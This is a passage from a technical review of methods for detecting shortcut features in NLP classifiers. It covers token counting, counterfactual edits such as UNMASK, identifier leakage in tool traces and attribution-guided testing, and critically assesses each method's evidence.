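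Clues that are weak individually can also predict the label well when combined. The five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI each appeared in only 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions. Yet a simple classifier given only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis labelled 67% of the test examples correctly, about twice the rate of always guessing the most common label.

### From association to reliance

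Gardner and colleagues tested whether models use the words that the z-test flags by giving classifiers one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. An ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, which is about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the words in context.

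*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* examines how fine-tuning changes a model's internal representation of a word. The researchers filtered Amazon reviews so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". To measure the shift, the researchers gave a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before and after fine-tuning to a reference classifier and averaged the change in its predictions. The result was 67.4 for "movie" and 0.03 for "film", which they had not filtered. After fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews, "movie" scored 0.09. However, the reference classifier was trained on unfiltered data, and an auditor with a suspicious dataset may not have a comparable classifier.

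Editing real texts is more direct. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label, such as an actor's name in a film review, and a good classifier's prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that reverses the correct label, such as "superb" to "awful", and the prediction should change too. To find shortcuts, auditors mostly need invariance tests, which are counterfactual edits that remove one feature and keep the correct label.

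### UNMASK, step by step

UNMASK, the method with which Ravuru and Srivastava search for shortcuts without attribution, combines counting with counterfactual edits. In their main experiment they applied it to MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with more varied texts than SNLI:

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples without labels, in batches of 40, and proposed 625 patterns, each with a short program to detect it.
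2. Software removed duplicates, and language models checked and repaired the programs. This left 172 patterns.
3. The researchers split the examples into two parts and tested each pattern's association with each label in the larger part, correcting for the number of tests. A pattern had to show the association again in the smaller part.
4. They dropped patterns that were nearly universal within a label or predicted it poorly, grouped patterns that tended to occur together, and kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.
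5. For each pattern, they looked at examples where it was present but the correct label was a different one, and checked whether the classifier still leaned towards the associated label.
6. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model judged the new label without seeing the old one.
7. They compared the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A pattern counted as used if the average drop exceeded 3 percentage points and was significant at the 1% level.

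BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts for all three training seeds. These are six of the patterns, with BERT's average drop:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Used | Used |
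| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Used | Used |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | Used | Not used |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | Used | Not used |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Not used | Not used |

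An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with the pattern as without it. A strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as proof of this, but the row is weak support. BERT's average drop was larger than for two patterns that counted as used, and it failed the significance test because there were only 27 edited pairs. The researchers estimated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With the same average and spread, about 70 pairs would have been enough.

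The RoBERTa results are better evidence. RoBERTa's probabilities dropped by less than 3 points on the same edited pairs for three patterns that BERT used. Token counts could not have predicted this difference because both models learned from the same data.

### How far to trust the edits

An edit meant to remove a pattern can also change the text's correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted, half from MNLI and half from a dataset of online comments. Of these, 98 removed the pattern and 94 kept the correct label. Under a strict reading, 45 of the 50 MNLI edits kept the label. The other five were borderline, for example where "never" had become "rarely".

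Even a few such errors matter when the measured effects are small. If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier could lower its probability for "contradiction" from 100% to 0% in those pairs and leave it unchanged in the rest. The average drop would be 10 points without any shortcut, which is more than BERT's drop for most of the contradiction patterns. This is a worst case, and changed labels are unlikely to explain BERT's drop where RoBERTa's probability barely changed on the same pairs. For the patterns that both models used, this comparison doesn't make changed labels a less likely explanation.

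The programs can also be narrower or broader than their descriptions. In one published edit, GPT-4o rewrote a hypothesis that "no one knows" a style of temple building to say that the style is "unknown" and temples "cannot" use it. The new sentence still contains a negation, but the edit passed because the program's word list includes "can't" and not "cannot". If BERT also reacts to "cannot", the test understates its reliance on negation. In the film reviews, one program was supposed to find "favorite" near a negation, but it counts the letters "no" anywhere in the text as a negation, even inside "know".

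The patterns overlap, so edits often removed several at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this makes the measured drop an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. When they removed patterns from the online comments one at a time, a pattern based on interjections no longer passed the check for BERT.

Gardner and colleagues show that using edited texts as training data removes word artifacts only if the edits change the correct label about half the time. If every edit reverses the label, a word that the editor leaves alone becomes associated with the opposite label in the edited texts. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where edits changed the answer slightly less than half the time, the z-test flagged almost none of the words. In a set of edited film reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the imbalances were as large as before the edits.

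### UNMASK compared with mutual information

Ravuru and Srivastava compared their patterns with the ten words that PMI ranked highest in the online comments. They used each list to make a BERT toxicity classifier less biased, then measured its accuracy in the worst of 16 groups. These groups were the toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic groups. They did not count how many real shortcuts each list contained.

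With a method that retrains only the classifier's last layer on balanced data, accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 64.8% with the PMI words and to 71.8% with UNMASK's patterns. Filtering the PMI words with UNMASK's statistical tests gave 68.2%, so about half of UNMASK's advantage came from better statistics rather than the language model's suggestions.

The order reversed with product of experts, where PMI reached 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. This method trains a second model on the suspected patterns alone and gives less weight to examples that the second model predicts confidently. For all eight groups, UNMASK's version was more accurate than PMI's on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava think UNMASK's version weakened the link between group names and toxicity more, so it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Averaged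 over the 16 combinations of group and toxicity, the two versions differed by less than half a percentage point.

On natural language inference, UNMASK did better than PMI with product of experts, but the evidence is weak. The test used sentence pairs that share many words without one entailing the other. PMI's only run got 40% right. UNMASK's three runs got 37%, 51% and 75%, so its lead could disappear with a different seed.

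### No reliance on sentiment words?

The edits confirmed none of UNMASK's patterns for IMDB, which were lists of sentiment words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". On SST-2, five of the ten patterns occurred often enough to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. Removing the patterns lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

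This result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words when the rest of the text expresses the same opinion. It gives little evidence of how much the words contribute when they are present. In an appendix, Ravuru and Srivastava describe the patterns as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", which taken literally would mean that a sentiment classifier ignores sentiment words. The design of the edits suggests a simpler explanation. Each edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, so a review that no longer calls the acting "superb" must still praise it in some other way, and the classifier can respond to that.

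The main text treats the zero as a successful control because sentiment words belong to the task. But the test would also have returned zero if it could not detect anything in long reviews, and IMDB reviews average 231 tokens and usually repeat their verdict. Planting a shortcut in the reviews and checking whether the edits detect it would show which explanation is right. The experiment also used only one model and one seed.

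### Redacting identifiers from tool records

*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how counting tokens and editing texts overturned an apparent scientific success. The team had fine-tuned a Qwen model with four billion parameters to predict whether an immune cell receptor binds to a peptide, a fragment of protein. Each input included the written output of five biological analysis tools. On peptides absent from the training data, the model reached an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A model without the tools got 0.49, so the tools seemed to supply useful evidence.

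To look for giveaways, the team trained simple logistic regressions on the text of the tool records. They used weighted counts of words and of short character sequences, first for all five records together and then for each tool alone:

| Text | Words | Sequences of 3 to 5 characters |
|---|---|---|
| All five tools | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Tool 3 (protein stability) | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Tool 5 (contact surface) | 0.48 | 0.53 |
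| Other tools | 0.46–0.49 | 0.47–0.50 |

Only the character counts for Tool 3 stood out. The largest weights belonged to fragments of a file name that contained a protein structure's identification number. Numbers beginning with 21 predicted binding, and those beginning with 17 predicted no binding. A lookup table using only the first two digits reached an AUROC of 0.70.

A word count misses this clue because each file name is a different word, and a count over the combined records misses it because the other tools' text obscures it. When Liu and colleagues added the other records to Tool 3's one at a time, the AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.60, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.49. Adding unrelated text had a similar effect.

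They then replaced the identification numbers with a placeholder throughout the test inputs, including Tool 5's record, which repeated them. They did not retrain the model:

| Test input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 |
| Identification numbers replaced | 0.50 |
| Peptide sequences replaced | 0.82 |
| Headings and field names replaced | 0.52 |

The peptides served as a control. Replacing them took more substitutions than replacing the numbers and did no damage, so placeholders alone don't explain the collapse. The last row is a reason for some caution, because it shows that the model can also fail when the layout of its input changes. That edit made about 70 times as many replacements as the edit to the numbers, and may have made the numbers harder for the model to recognise. Replacing each number with another valid one would have tested the same dependence without changing the layout.

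### Editing the tokens that attribution selects

Auditors can also use attribution to choose which words to edit. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested four small fine-tuned classifiers on film reviews, news items and reports from software projects. They scored each word by masking it and recording how much the output changed. A language model then removed the highest-scored word or replaced it with a weaker one, such as "superb" with "good". Automatic checks rejected edits that changed the meaning too much or sounded unnatural.

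After these checks, 4.6% of edits to high-scoring words changed the prediction, compared with 3.9% of edits to randomly chosen words. The 0.7-point difference is statistically reliable (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.2) but small. The headline result, 2.3 times as many valid failures as with simpler strategies, mostly reflects the language model's better rewriting. It compares rewriting with mechanical changes, such as deleting or inserting a word, rather than attribution with random choice. When the language model inserted distracting words instead, attribution made no reliable difference.

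On film reviews, deleting the highest-scoring word changed 17.6% of a DistilBERT classifier's predictions, but the checks removed most of these apparent failures, leaving 1.7%. Reviewers judged 74% of the language model's replacements in a sample of edits valid and fluent, compared with 19% of plain deletions. An auditor who deletes high-scoring words and counts the changed predictions will therefore greatly overestimate how often the classifier is at fault.

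The checks were lenient. The meaning check required only an 8% probability that each text entails the other. One published example changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its scores pass both checks, although many readers would no longer call the sentence positive.

The method found plausible shortcuts. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European shares changed the predicted topic. Deleting the word "bug" from a report made some classifiers miss a software fault, even though the report still described an error. Whether "bug" is an artifact is again a matter of judgement, since people use the word to report software faults.

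### What each method costs and establishes

| | Counting | Attribution | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | Labelled texts | A trained classifier, often with access to its gradients | A trained classifier and edits that keep the correct label |
| Main expense | One pass through the texts | From one to thousands of model runs per text | Writing and checking the edits |
| Establishes | Association with a label, with a known rate of false alarms | Candidates for reliance | Reliance on whatever the edit changed |
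| Main weakness | Finds only the kinds of pattern that someone counts | Scores also reflect the method and the model | Edits can change the label or other features |

Counting tokens takes little compute and can be done before any model exists. For 1,000 texts, integrated gradients with 50 steps take 50,000 gradient computations, which is manageable for a BERT-sized model. With Chen and Besenk's setup, an edit took 4.7 seconds when a language model wrote it and 0.2 seconds when a simple rule did, or about 79 minutes and 4 minutes for 1,000 edits. UNMASK's run on MNLI cost about $9.50 in language model fees, including $6.90 for writing the edits. Human review of the edits would cost more than any of this, and automated pipelines mostly skip it.

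No study seems to have audited the same data separately with attribution, counts and edits and then compared the results. Ravuru and Srivastava used counts and edits, as did Liu and colleagues, but neither team computed attribution scores for its model. Chen and Besenk used attribution and edits but did not count words in the training data. Haimes and colleagues used attribution and counts but not edits.

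Pezeshkpour and colleagues came closest to measuring what attribution adds to token counts, using the ratings that appear in film reviews. They edited the ratings, scored tokens with integrated gradients, and counted words in training reviews similar to the one under inspection. But they had decided in advance to examine ratings, and they did not count words over the whole dataset. It is therefore still unknown how many shortcuts attribution would add to those an auditor could find from counts alone.
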